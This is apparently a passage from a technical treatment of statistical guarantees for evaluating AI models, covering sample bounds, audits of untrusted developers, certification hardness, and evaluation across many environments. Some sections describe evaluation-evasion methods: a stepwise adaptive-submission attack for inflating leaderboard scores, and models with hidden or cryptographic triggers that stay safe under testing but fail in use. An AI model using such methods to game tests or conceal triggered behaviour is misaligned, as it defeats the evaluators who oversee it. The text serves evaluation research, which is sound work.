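Suppose a protocol meets the guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05 and returns an estimate of 0.11. If every model in F has an error rate of either 0.05 or 0.30, the estimate is certainly off by more than ε. The guarantee allows this because such an estimate is rare for both kinds of model. It therefore does not imply that the true error rate lies between 0.06 and 0.16 with probability 95%. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as making this kind of claim.

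The same problem arises with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a test gives the right verdict with probability 95% for every system, and 1% of the systems that developers submit are unreliable. Out of 10,000 systems, the test correctly fails 95 of the 100 unreliable ones and wrongly fails 495 of the 9,900 reliable ones. Only 16% of the 590 systems that fail are unreliable, so most "unreliable" verdicts are wrong, even though each system had a 95% chance of a correct verdict.

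The guarantee does limit how often a reader will face such a result. For any prior, the posterior probability that the estimate is off by more than ε, averaged over all possible transcripts, equals the mean of r(f), which is at most δ. When δ = 0.05, Markov's inequality implies at most a 10% chance of a transcript that makes the posterior probability of a miss 50% or higher. In the example, "unreliable" verdicts, most of which are wrong, make up 5.9% of all results. These limits apply before the test, and turning a known result into a probability about the particular model requires a prior.

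### Yao's principle

Worst-case and averaged guarantees are closely related. Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, says that the two coincide if the average uses the hardest possible prior. Fix the number of queries n and the tolerance ε. Then two quantities are equal:

- the smallest δ that any protocol with n queries can guarantee for every model in F;
- the largest value, over all priors, of the smallest average failure probability that a protocol without coins can achieve.

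For example, suppose the task family contains four sums, and F contains one flawless model and four flawed ones, each of which always gets exactly one sum wrong. The evaluator may ask two questions and must then say whether the model is flawless.

One protocol draws two of the sums at random. If either answer is wrong, it reports "flawed". If both are right, it reports "flawless" with probability 2/3 and "flawed" with probability 1/3, so it fails on the flawless model with probability 1/3. On a flawed model, it misses the error with probability 1/2 and then reports "flawless" with probability 2/3, so it also fails with probability 1/3.

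To see that no protocol does better, take a prior that gives the flawless model probability 1/3 and each flawed model 1/6. As long as the answers are right, a protocol without coins always asks about the same two sums. If it then reports "flawless", it fails on the two models that err on the other sums, and those models have a total probability of 1/3. If it reports "flawed", it fails on the flawless model, which also has probability 1/3.

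Coins can't lower the best average failure probability under a known prior, because a protocol with coins is a random choice among protocols without coins. Its average failure probability is an average of theirs, so it can't be below the smallest of them. Its worst-case failure probability is at least as large as its average under any prior. So for any prior, the smallest average failure probability among protocols without coins is a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability of every protocol with coins. This is one half of the principle. The other half, that some prior makes the bound exact, follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem when the number of models and protocols is finite.

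Proofs that a task needs many queries use only the easier half. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) uses it to bound the number of function values that an optimization algorithm needs. The earlier argument about 101 hidden errors also used it, and Wu and colleagues draw a random model for the same reason when they prove a lower bound for several environments. The random model in these proofs helps find a hard case, but the (epsilon, delta) guarantee still has to hold for every model.

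The same calculation gives the number of queries needed to certify a model as flawless on all 1,000,000 additions. If F contains a perfect model and every model that errs on exactly one pair, the smallest possible δ after n queries is m/(1 + m), where m = 1 − n/1,000,000 is the chance of missing the bad pair. Reaching δ = 0.05 takes 947,369 queries. A prior that makes bad pairs very unlikely would allow far fewer queries, but the reader would have to accept that prior.

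The hardest prior depends on the target. With three queries about the four sums, the best protocol fails with probability 1/5. Under the prior that was hardest for two queries, a protocol without coins fails with probability only 1/6, so that prior no longer gives an exact bound. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, point out this weakness for algorithms that compute yes-or-no functions and prove a version of the principle that supplies one distribution hard at every error level.

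### Fixing the model before drawing the test

The guarantee holds for every model that doesn't depend on the protocol's randomness. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality assumes that each response has mean μ, the true error rate. This is true when the evaluator draws pairs for a model that already exists, but not when a developer trains the model on the 738 drawn pairs. As described earlier, a model trained that way can get a perfect score and still err on every other pair.

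Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, causes smaller errors of the same kind. Suppose a model errs on 30% of new questions but has memorized the answers to 20% of the test. Its expected measured error rate is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would reduce the random variation around 0.24 but not the gap between 0.24 and 0.30.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) assume that data collection starts only after training ends and that the model does not change afterwards. They note that, under these conditions, independent samples from the right distribution are enough to keep the developer from fitting the model to the test. A public benchmark cannot meet the first condition for models trained after its release.

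### Many models and one test set

A guarantee for every model is not a guarantee that all estimates are right at once. If an evaluator tests 100 models at δ = 0.05, up to five estimates may be off by more than ε on average. To make all of them reliable together, the evaluator can use the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k models, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of δ/k, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires

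n ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this raises the number of queries per model from 738 to 1,659 when k = 100, and to 2,580 when k = 10,000. All the models can answer the same questions, because the union bound does not require the estimates to be independent.

The union bound also applies when a developer tests many models and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Couteau and colleagues cite the same study for cases where developers fitted models to a biased evaluation distribution and the results did not generalize. If 27 models are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score is typically about two standard errors better than their true level. With a true error rate of 0.30 and a test of 738 pairs, the best measured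 error rate would be around 0.27. A test of 1,397 queries would keep all 27 estimates, including the published one, within 0.05 of their true values with probability at least 95%.

This reasoning holds only if the developer fixes all the models before the draw. Keeping the test questions secret is not enough if the developer sees each score before building the next model. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple attack in 2015. For a test of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a + b greater than 999?", it works as follows.

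1. Submit 99 models that answer every question by a fixed random guess, and note their scores.
2. Reverse all the answers of each model that scored below 50%.
3. Build a final model that answers each question by majority vote among the 99.

On new questions, the final model is right half the time. On a test of 738 questions, it scores about 61%, because every model in the vote gets slightly more than half of that test right. On a test of 1,659 questions, which is enough for the guarantee to cover 100 models fixed in advance, it still scores about 58%, which differs from its true accuracy by more than the tolerance of 0.05.

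A union bound still works here, but it has to cover every model the developer might have submitted. Suppose the developer follows a fixed plan and the evaluator rounds each published score to a multiple of 0.05, which leaves 21 possible scores. The second model depends on the first score, the third on the first two, and so on. Over 100 submissions, the plan contains about 10¹³¹ possible models. A union bound over all of them requires about 61,000 queries.

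Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less by publishing a new score only if the model beats the best published score by at least a fixed step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.05, the published error rate can fall at most 20 times, and the plan contains only about 10²³ possible models.

| How the developer chooses 100 models | Test questions that are enough |
|---|---|
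| All fixed before the draw | 1,659 |
| One by one, with Ladder feedback | 11,398 |
| One by one, seeing every score rounded to 0.05 | 61,030 |
| One by one, with a new test for each model | 165,900 in total |

The table gives upper bounds for ε = δ = 0.05, which apply to the measured error rates before rounding. Also in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to the answers an analyst receives from a reused test set. Each answer then reveals little about any single item, which limits how closely later models can fit the test. These methods control only what the scores reveal, so they give no protection if the questions themselves leak.

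### When the developer supplies the results

In some audits, the developer runs most of the test and the auditor has to decide whether to believe the results. Couteau and colleagues study this as an interactive proof, a protocol in which an untrusted prover (here, the developer) tries to convince a verifier (the auditor) of a claim.

The developer claims that the model's error rate μ is equal to some number σ. The protocol has two distances, ε_c < ε_f, and must satisfy two conditions:

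- Completeness: if |μ − σ| ≤ ε_c and the developer follows the protocol, the auditor accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if |μ − σ| > ε_f, the auditor accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the developer does.

Repetition can bring both error probabilities closer to zero. There is no requirement when the distance lies between ε_c and ε_f. The soundness condition must hold for every model and every strategy the developer might use, and the developer may have unlimited computing power and know the correct result for every item.

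The protocol below is a spot check. Suppose the developer claims an error rate of 0.10, with ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.06, so the gap g = ε_f − ε_c is 0.05. With the constants from Couteau and colleagues' analysis, the protocol keeps both error probabilities below 5%.

1. The auditor draws 14,023 pairs at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a list that marks each answer as right or wrong.
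3. The auditor rejects if the error rate on the list is more than ε_c + g/2 = 0.035 away from 0.10.
4. Otherwise the auditor picks 294 entries at random, runs the model on those pairs, and rejects if any result differs from the list.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the model's error rate on the sample is within 0.0125 of its true error rate with probability at least 97.5%. When it is, an honest developer passes. If the claimed error rate of 0.10 is off by more than 0.06, the sample error rate differs from 0.10 by more than 0.0475, and a list that passes step 3 must contain false entries for more than 1.25% of the pairs. The chance that 294 random checks miss all the false entries is below 2.5%.

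An auditor working alone would need 2,952 queries by Hoeffding's inequality for the same gap and the same 5%. The developer's help saves the auditor more queries as the gap narrows. At g = 0.01, the auditor needs 1,474 queries with that help and 73,778 without it. The auditor's queries grow as 1/g and the developer's as 1/g². Couteau and colleagues design protocols with the same numbers of queries and shorter messages.

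They also prove that these rates are the best possible. A dishonest developer can take a model with extra errors on a share 3g/2 of the items and answer as if those errors did not exist. The auditor notices only by checking one of the affected items, which takes on the order of 1/g checks. The two parties together need on the order of 1/g² queries. If fewer were enough, an auditor could estimate the error rate by simulating an honest developer, which is impossible with so few queries. To avoid any risk of rejecting an honest developer, a protocol needs a total number of queries proportional to the number of items, for claims well inside the range from 0 to 1.

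Exact comparison works only if the model gives the same answer when the auditor repeats a question. If the model samples its answers, the item must include the random seed. When humans judge the answers, the developer's judges may also disagree with the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues allow for this if the average disagreement is known to be at most some κ below g/2. The effective gap then shrinks to g − 2κ, so judges who disagree on 1% of the answers reduce a gap of 0.05 to 0.03.

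How much the auditor saves also depends on where the items come from. If they come from real users, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them, and no exchange with the developer can reduce that number unless the error rates are close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates the items from random numbers, which is easy for addition, the auditor has to generate only the items to be checked.

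Many auditors can share one test if the parties fix the model, the generator and the scoring rules before a lottery draw supplies the random numbers that determine the items. The developer runs the model on all the items once, and each auditor spot-checks the results using private random choices. By the union bound, a sample of 8 ln(2k/δ)/g² items is enough to estimate the results under k scoring rules to within g/4 with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten rules, g = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 19,173 items. The developer must not change the model after the draw, because a model trained on those items could pass every spot check and still fail on other items.

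## What the model family contributes

The (ε, δ) guarantee covers every model in the family F and no others, so choosing F means assuming that the model under test belongs to it. A protocol that meets the guarantee on a large family also meets it on any subset of that family, so narrowing F never increases the number of queries needed and often greatly reduces it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an addition model adds all 1,000,000 pairs correctly, and every model in F always gives the same answer to the same pair. At δ = 0.05, the following numbers of random queries are enough.

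| What the evaluator assumes about the model | Queries |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 947,369 |
| It is flawless or errs on at least 0.1% of pairs | 2,995 |
| It is flawless or errs on at least 1% of pairs | 299 |
| It is flawless or errs on at least 10% of pairs | 29 |

Correct answers cannot confirm the assumptions behind the smaller numbers. A model that errs on 500 pairs, or 0.05%, belongs to none of the last three families, but it has an 86% chance of getting all 299 random pairs right. If it does, an evaluator who had assumed the 1% gap would report it as flawless. Answers can sometimes refute an assumption. If F contains only models that err at close carries, as in the rule that Bie and colleagues tested, a wrong answer to 111 + 111, which has no close carry, shows that the model is not in F.

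An average error rate needs no such assumption, as the bound of 738 random draws showed. A claim about exact correctness or the worst case does need it because, as Wu and colleagues note, if F is unrestricted, any finite transcript also fits another model that gives the same answers to the queried items and behaves arbitrarily on the rest.

### Counting the failures of a small circuit

A natural restriction is to limit the model's size. A small model cannot store a long list of unrelated exceptions, so its failures might follow a pattern that tests can find. Wu and colleagues examine this idea for Boolean circuits, which take n bits as input and compute one output bit through gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. An output of 1 means the model fails on that input, and the capability C(f) is the number of inputs on which it fails.

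Their Theorem 3.10 concerns the family of all circuits with at most s gates, where s is at least some constant times n and n is large enough. If

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

no protocol with at most T queries can estimate C(f) to within M with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit in the family.

The proof follows the earlier argument about 101 wrong pairs, except that the failures form an interval, because an arbitrary set of failures may require a large circuit. Each input represents a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and W = 2M + 1. With probability 1/2, the circuit never fails. Otherwise it fails on exactly W consecutive numbers, with a random starting point. The chance that T queries hit this interval is at most about TW/2ⁿ, which is at most 1/4. As before, the evaluation's failure probability is at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 the guarantee allows.

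It remains to show that a small circuit can compute the interval, which means checking that x ≥ a and x ≤ b, where a and b are the ends of the interval. For the first check, the circuit goes through the bits of x from lowest to highest and keeps a running result, which starts as 1. Where a has a 1, the new result is the bit of x AND the old result. Where a has a 0, it is the bit of x OR the old result. For a = 5, which is 101 in binary, this gives "highest bit AND (middle bit OR lowest bit)", which is 1 only for 5, 6 and 7. The second check works the same way after NOT gates flip the bits of x. A final AND combines the two checks, for a total of at most 3n + 1 gates.

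Twenty bits are enough to write down a pair of numbers from 0 to 999. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs of that length, and for M = 50 the theorem's condition allows T = 2,595 queries. So a circuit of 61 gates can compute a pattern of 101 failures, and 2,595 queries are too few to count them. Such a circuit can be fully described in fewer than 1,000 bits, and the evaluator receives more than twice that many bits in answers. But almost all the answers are passes wherever the interval of failures lies, so they carry very little information about it.

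Limiting a model's size therefore does not let an evaluator count its failures by testing. With 100-bit inputs, even a count within a million of the true number takes more than 10²³ queries, though the error rate is still easy to estimate. The theorem applies only to black-box tests. Someone who could read the gates of the interval circuit would find a and b directly.

One step of the proof needs a small correction. Wu and colleagues bound the chance that T queries hit the interval by TW/2ⁿ, but the interval has only 2ⁿ − W + 1 possible starting points, so the bound should be TW/(2ⁿ − W + 1). With 16 inputs and an interval of three, a query near the middle hits with probability 3/14, which is more than their bound of 3/16. The difference is negligible for short intervals, and in the 20-bit example the bound only changes from 0.24995 to 0.24998. The theorem still holds for the longest intervals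 that its condition allows. These contain at most a quarter of the inputs, so the chance of a hit stays below 1/3 and the failure probability stays above 1/3.

### Parity functions

For some families, an exact count takes only a few queries. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. Each has a set S of bit positions and equals 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1. If S is empty, the function is always 0 and the model never fails.

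If S is not empty, the model fails on exactly half of the inputs. This is because the inputs can be grouped into pairs that differ only at one chosen position in S. Flipping that bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the model fails on exactly one input in each pair. For 20-bit inputs, the number of failures is therefore either 0 or 524,288.

An evaluator can draw five inputs at random and report 2ⁿ⁻¹ failures if the model fails any of them and 0 otherwise. The report is wrong only if the model is flawed and passes all five, and a flawed model does so with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. Otherwise the count is exact, so the protocol meets the guarantee at δ = 0.05 for any n.

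The evaluator can also avoid randomness by asking n queries, each with a single 1 in a different position. The model fails the i-th query exactly when position i belongs to S, so the answers reveal the whole function. Any deterministic protocol needs at least n queries, because with fewer, the model would pass every query for some nonempty S.

Parity functions require fewer queries than intervals because a flawed model in the parity family fails on half of all inputs, whereas one that fails on a short interval fails on few. Circuit size doesn't explain the difference, since a parity function of 20 bits takes up to 76 AND, OR and NOT gates by the usual construction, slightly more than an interval. If F contained both kinds of function, the evaluator would need as many queries as for intervals. A real model's failures are unlikely to form a parity function, and Wu and colleagues leave open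 which other families allow exact counts.

### Certification from examples

Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results for neural networks, including transformers, the networks behind current language models. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove such a result for a simplified transformer in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They ask how many labelled examples it takes to certify, from behaviour alone, that a trained candidate equals the intended target.

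A certificate is a list of inputs with their correct answers such that every model in F that gets the whole list right agrees with the target on every input. It corresponds to a protocol that uses no randomness, returns a yes-or-no verdict and has δ = 0. Someone who knows the target and the family may choose the list, so this is the best case for a tester.

Every finite family has at least one member with a short certificate. Any input on which the models disagree splits them into two groups. If F has N members, repeatedly choosing such an input and keeping the smaller group leaves a single model after at most log₂ N steps (rounded up), and the chosen inputs form its certificate.

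Allowing one extra gate in the model family F can make certification as hard as possible. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show this for circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. If a threshold circuit with at most s gates and depth at most d computes the target, where d is at least 2, and F contains all threshold circuits with up to s + 1 gates and depth at most d, then the certificate must contain all 2ⁿ inputs.

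1. Choose any input x*. Build a gate that gives weight +1 to each position where x* has a 1 and weight −1 to each position where it has a 0. Set its threshold to the number of 1s in x*. Only x* itself reaches the threshold.
2. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough, positive or negative, to reverse the output.
3. On every other input, the new gate outputs 0 and changes nothing. The new circuit therefore differs from the target only at x*.

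There is such a circuit for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and each example in the certificate rules out only one circuit. Allowing a failure probability of δ = 0.05 hardly helps, because a randomized test still needs about 95% of the inputs, by the earlier calculation for models with a single wrong pair.

For some targets, a certificate whose length is polynomial in n is enough if F includes only circuits with up to s gates, but they need exponentially many examples if F also includes circuits with s + 1 gates. An evaluator would have to know the circuit's exact size to benefit from the shorter certificate. In the simplified transformer, the corresponding change is one more attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input) and six more coordinates in the network's internal vectors.

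The difficulty remains even if we tolerate a fixed number of mistakes. If the extra gate checks only 13 of 20 bits, it recognizes a block of 128 inputs and can cause mistakes on at least 64 of them. There are 8,192 such blocks, so a certificate that allows at most 50 mistakes needs at least 8,192 examples. If we tolerate a fixed share of all inputs, certificates of polynomial length exist for these families, but a share of 1% allows more than 10,000 mistakes on 20-bit inputs.

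Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then look at binary addition. The model receives two n-bit numbers a and b and a proposed sum z, and must decide whether z = a + b. Two threshold gates can do this. The first detects whether z is greater than a + b. The output gate computes z − a − b, subtracts a large amount if the first gate fired, and accepts if the result is at least 0. A third gate can make the circuit accept every z whenever a equals one particular number. For n = 10 there are 1,024 of these altered circuits, and ruling them all out takes at least 1,024 examples, or about 10,000 if the tester draws them at random.

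The altered circuits are artificial, so the second experiment used transformers whose mistakes came from ordinary training. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 of them for each of three lengths, with extra supervision on the sum bits and carries. The models had to pass a training check and a validation check without errors. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and included, for each pair, the correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit flipped. The test set contained the same kinds of questions for a quarter of all pairs, none of which the models had seen.

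| Length of a and b | Models with test errors, out of 150 | Median errors among these models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

The increase may come partly from checking a smaller share of the possible pairs. The maximum size of the checks stayed the same, while the number of possible pairs grew from 65,536 to almost 17 million.

These models have excellent average accuracy. At 10 bits, a flawed model typically made five errors on a test set of 3,145,728 examples. But no two of the ten flawed models erred on the same example, so catching all ten takes at least ten examples, and far more if the examples are drawn at random. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis calculate that a tester would have to draw 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. The number is this high because a model with only one error passes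 until the tester draws that example.

More targeted sampling helped somewhat. For each pair, the researchers kept only the correct sum and three versions of it, each with one of the highest bits flipped. At 12 bits, this smaller set still contained 80% of the inputs on which some model erred, but one flawed model made no errors on it. These results show that training does not rule out all the awkward models, even with the extra supervision. It is still an open question whether training rules out enough of them to make certification easier than the theorems suggest.

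### Behaviour that depends on a hidden condition

The interval circuits and the altered addition circuits fail only on particular inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a related family in which such inputs are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that a company tests on data with little snow and sells to someone in a snowy region. In the paper's formal model, a hidden yes-or-no variable inside the system depends on the input. The paper calls inputs that switch this variable on "triggers". On all other inputs, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one.

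Srivastava uses ε for an upper bound on the share of triggers among test inputs and δ for a lower bound on their share in real use, not for a tolerance and a failure probability. Below, p_test and p_use denote these shares. L is the difference in expected loss between triggers and other inputs.

He first considers passive testing, in which the evaluator draws m inputs independently from the test distribution. For any estimate of the expected loss in real use, the expected absolute error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

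(p_use L/4)(1 − p_test)ᵐ.

Suppose an addition model is wrong whenever the prompt contains a dollar sign and right otherwise. Dollar signs appear in 1 of every 10,000 test prompts and in half of the prompts in real use. With 738 test prompts, the bound is about 0.116. The earlier condition on two models gives a sharper result here. The flawed model has an error rate of 0.5 in real use and a perfect model has 0, but the total variation distance between their transcripts is only 0.07, so no protocol that draws 738 prompts in this way can meet the guarantee for both models at δ = 0.05 with a tolerance below 0.25.

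An evaluator needs about 30,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that contains a dollar sign. Even then, the evaluator learns that the model fails on such prompts but not how common they are in real use.

An evaluator who can draw prompts from real use avoids this problem. Srivastava's bound therefore shows how wrong an evaluation can be when the evaluator lacks the knowledge of the task family that Wu and colleagues assume.

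Adaptive testers choose their own queries and need not follow the test distribution. Against them, Srivastava makes the set of triggers itself random. A hash function, which assigns a random-looking number to each input, turns each one into a trigger with probability p_test. Every new query then has the same chance of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it. For at least one model in this family, the expected error is at least

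(p_test L/4)(1 − m p_test).

This bound contains p_test instead of p_use because randomly placed triggers are, on average, equally common in testing and in use. In the example the bound is about 0.00002, which is too small to prevent an evaluator from estimating an error rate to within 0.05. It matters only to an evaluator who needs to measure very rare failures precisely.

The abstract Srivastava posted with the paper gives a much larger adaptive bound, p_use L/16, or about 0.03 in the example, but the paper proves only the smaller one. The abstract also states that the inputs in real use must be spread over a large domain. The theorem omits this condition but needs it, because if users only ever asked for 5 + 5, the tester could ask the same question and learn the model's loss in real use exactly.

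Srivastava uses cryptography to combine adaptive testing with a large gap between testing and use. The model contains a secret function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a key. Each input is a pair of strings, and it is a trigger if the function turns the second string into the first. Someone with the key can make every input in real use a trigger, but a tester with limited computing time, who can neither compute nor reverse the function, has almost no chance of finding one. The result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. Srivastava stresses that all his bounds concern worst-case families and do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

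He proposes getting around these limits with access to the model's internals. A black-box tester has to come across a trigger by chance, but someone who can inspect the model can look for the hidden variable itself. He assumes a probe that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the condition is on. The difficulty then depends on the probe's accuracy instead of how rare the triggers are in testing.

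Let α₁ be the probability that the probe flags a trigger, and α₀ the probability that it leaves another input unflagged. Let γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that guesses blindly and 1 for a perfect one. If the probe flags a share q of the inputs in real use, the share of triggers is

p_use = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

With α₀ = 0.95 and α₁ = 0.85, γ is 0.8, and a flagged share of 21% means that 20% of the inputs are triggers.

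To estimate the expected loss in real use, Srivastava combines this share with separate estimates of the loss on triggers and on other inputs. With ε and δ again having their usual meanings, he states that 18 ln(12/δ)/(γ²ε²) samples from testing and the same number from real use are enough. For γ = 0.8 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 61,658 of each. He assumes that the hidden variable has only two states, that the evaluator knows the probe's accuracy, and that samples from real use are available. The last assumption weakens the case considerably, because an evaluator who can score answers to prompts from real use needs only 738 such prompts and no probe.

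The proof also contains a mistake. Srivastava's formula for the loss on triggers is supposed to correct for the probe's errors, but his algebra yields that loss multiplied by the share of triggers. Suppose the model in the example always fails on triggers and never on other inputs, so its true error rate is 0.20. Even with unlimited data from real use, his formulas give about 0.10. Weighting each group by its size corrects the formulas, but the probe's accuracy then cancels out and the result is the plain average loss over all inputs.

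The formula for the share of triggers is correct, however, and it doesn't require scoring the model's answers. If an evaluator has found the dollar-sign problem and measured how often the model fails on such prompts, a probe could help estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. The evaluator would still need to measure α₁, which takes a supply of inputs that switch the condition on.

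## How many queries the guarantee costs across many tasks

Estimating the average error rate on one task takes at most 738 queries at ε = δ = 0.05, whatever the model family. Evaluators often want to know how a model does in several settings, such as different groups of users or kinds of sums. Wu and colleagues call these settings environments. Each of the m environments has a known distribution of items, p₁, …, pₘ, and all share one loss with values between 0 and 1. The capability is the risk profile μ₁, …, μₘ, and the metric is the largest difference in any entry, so all m estimates must be within ε of the truth at once.

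### Separate samples

The plain protocol draws a separate sample from each of the m environments. The union bound and Hoeffding's inequality give a sample size of ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) queries per environment, as they do when many models are tested together. With 20 environments and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 1,337 queries each and 26,740 in total.

If the environments share no items, the total number of queries must grow at least in proportion to m. For example, the 1,000,000 additions can be divided into 20 environments by their first number (0 to 49, 50 to 99, and so on). Let F contain every model whose error probability in each environment is either just under 0.45 or just over 0.55. An estimate with a tolerance of 0.05 has to distinguish these two values in every environment, and answers from one environment give no information about the others. This takes at least about 132 queries per environment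 on average, or 2,640 for all 20, by the lower bound used earlier for two-threshold verdicts. Wu and colleagues prove in general that the total must be at least of order m/ε². The plain protocol exceeds this by a factor of order log(m/δ).

### One sample for all environments

When environments overlap, one answer can count towards several of them. For example, the sum 147 + 255 belongs to the additions with an odd first number and also to those with two numbers below 500. Wu and colleagues use this in a shared protocol.

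1. Choose a single distribution q that gives a positive probability to every item that can occur in any environment.
2. Draw n items independently from q and record the model's loss on each.
3. For each environment i, multiply the loss on each item z by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z).
4. Divide these weighted losses into blocks of equal size, average each block, and report the median of the block averages as the estimate of μᵢ.

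Step 3 is called importance weighting. It gives the right mean because item z is drawn with probability q(z) and its loss is then multiplied by pᵢ(z)/q(z). On average, z contributes pᵢ(z) times its expected loss, as it would in environment i.

The cost of reweighting is extra variance, since a few items with large weights can dominate the average. The χ² divergence measures this:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z)(p(z)/q(z) − 1)², summed over all items z.

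The χ²-divergence χ²(p‖q) is 0 when p and q are equal, and large when p often produces items that are rare under q. The mean square of the weights is 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q), and because losses are at most 1, the variance of a weighted loss is no larger than that. The χ²-radius V of the environments is the largest of the m divergences χ²(pᵢ‖q), minimized over q.

The number of queries follows in three steps.

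1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random variable is more than ε from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε². The average of s weighted losses has variance at most (1 + V)/s, so a block of s = 8(1 + V)/ε² items misses by more than ε with probability at most 1/8.
2. As with the median of repeated runs, the chance that the median misses falls exponentially with the number of blocks, so a number of order log(m/δ) brings it below δ/m.
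3. By the union bound, all m medians are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, even though they share the same answers.

Multiplying the size of a block by the number of blocks gives a total of order

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε².

The medians protect against rare, very large weights. In an environment where one prompt in ten is a doubling problem and the rest are uniform additions, a pair of equal numbers has a weight of 100.9 if q is uniform. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it would multiply the number of queries by about 10,000, whereas the mean square weight is only 11. Choosing q well helps even more. If the evaluator needs both this environment and the uniform one, drawing half of the items from each keeps every weight at or below 2.

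In the same way, an equal mixture of m environments keeps every weight at or below m, so V is at most m − 1. V equals m − 1 when the environments share no items, and the shared protocol then has no advantage over separate samples. Wu and colleagues also give a bound that accounts for overlap. It uses the Shtarkov sum S, which is the sum, over all items, of the largest probability that any environment gives each item. If q is proportional to these largest probabilities, no weight exceeds S, so V is at most S − 1. S is 1 when all the environments are identical and m when they share no items.

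### Twenty overlapping environments

Suppose 20 environments are each uniform on half of a common pool. In the pool of 1,000,000 additions, one environment might cover the pairs with an even first number, and another the pairs whose second number is below 500. If q is uniform on the whole pool, an item has a weight of 2 in the environments that contain it and 0 in the others. The mean square weight is 2, so V is at most 1.

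With the constants from the proof, the block medians require 57,600 queries, because each block needs 6,400 items and it takes nine blocks to bring the failure probability below 0.05/20. That is more than twice as many queries as separate samples require. But since no weight exceeds 2, the evaluator can use ordinary averages instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, values between 0 and 2 require four times as many draws as values between 0 and 1, so 5,348 queries are enough for all 20 environments together.

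The evaluator can halve this number again by replacing the weight of 2 with a plain average of the losses on the items that fell in the environment. The weight of 2 is based on the expectation that half of the sample falls in each environment, but the actual share varies. The items that fell in the environment are uniform draws from it, so Hoeffding's bound applies to their average loss. Averaging the bound over the random number of these items shows that 2,678 queries are enough.

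| Protocol for the 20 environments | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|
| Separate samples | 26,740 |
| Shared sample, medians of block averages | 57,600 |
| Shared sample, weighted averages | 5,348 |
| Shared sample, plain average within each half | 2,678 |

### Does the cost have to grow with V?

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for protocols that draw items independently from a fixed q. Let W be the largest mean square weight of any environment, which is at least 1 + V. Such a protocol needs on the order of W/ε² queries, provided no single weight exceeds a small constant times W/ε.

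To see why, take the environment whose mean square weight is W and write w(z) for its weights. Suppose one model errs on item z with probability 1/2 + εw(z)/W and another with probability 1/2 − εw(z)/W. The condition on the weights keeps both probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8. The models' expected losses in this environment differ by 2ε, but a single draw from q provides evidence of order only ε²/W, so distinguishing them takes on the order of W/ε² draws. A similar result holds for adaptive protocols, with a corresponding condition on the items they tend to query.

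This bound's constants are loose. In the example with 20 halves, it rules out only samples of three or fewer queries, while the earlier argument about a single error rate already shows that about 270 are needed.

Wu and colleagues suspect that some condition on rare items is necessary, because an item can have a very large weight and still hardly affect the expected loss. They leave open whether the lower bound in terms of V holds without such a condition, but an example with additions shows that it does not. Suppose there are a million environments, one for each pair of numbers. In the environment for 147 + 255, 1% of the prompts ask for that sum and the other 99% are uniform draws. Any q gives at least one pair a probability of one in a million or less. In that pair's environment, the mean square weight is at least 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 100, so V is at least 99 and, for ε = 0.05, V/ε² is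 at least 39,600.

Yet 1,153 uniform draws are enough for all million environments. The evaluator reports the same measured error rate for each one. With probability at least 95%, this rate is within 0.04 of the true error rate on uniform pairs. The one special pair changes an environment's expected loss by at most 0.01. If the numbers can have up to ten digits, V is above 10¹⁵ and 1,153 queries are still enough, so the unconditional bound fails whatever its constant factor. Wu and colleagues suggest that a truncated version of the χ²-radius might better describe the number of queries needed, and this example supports the idea.

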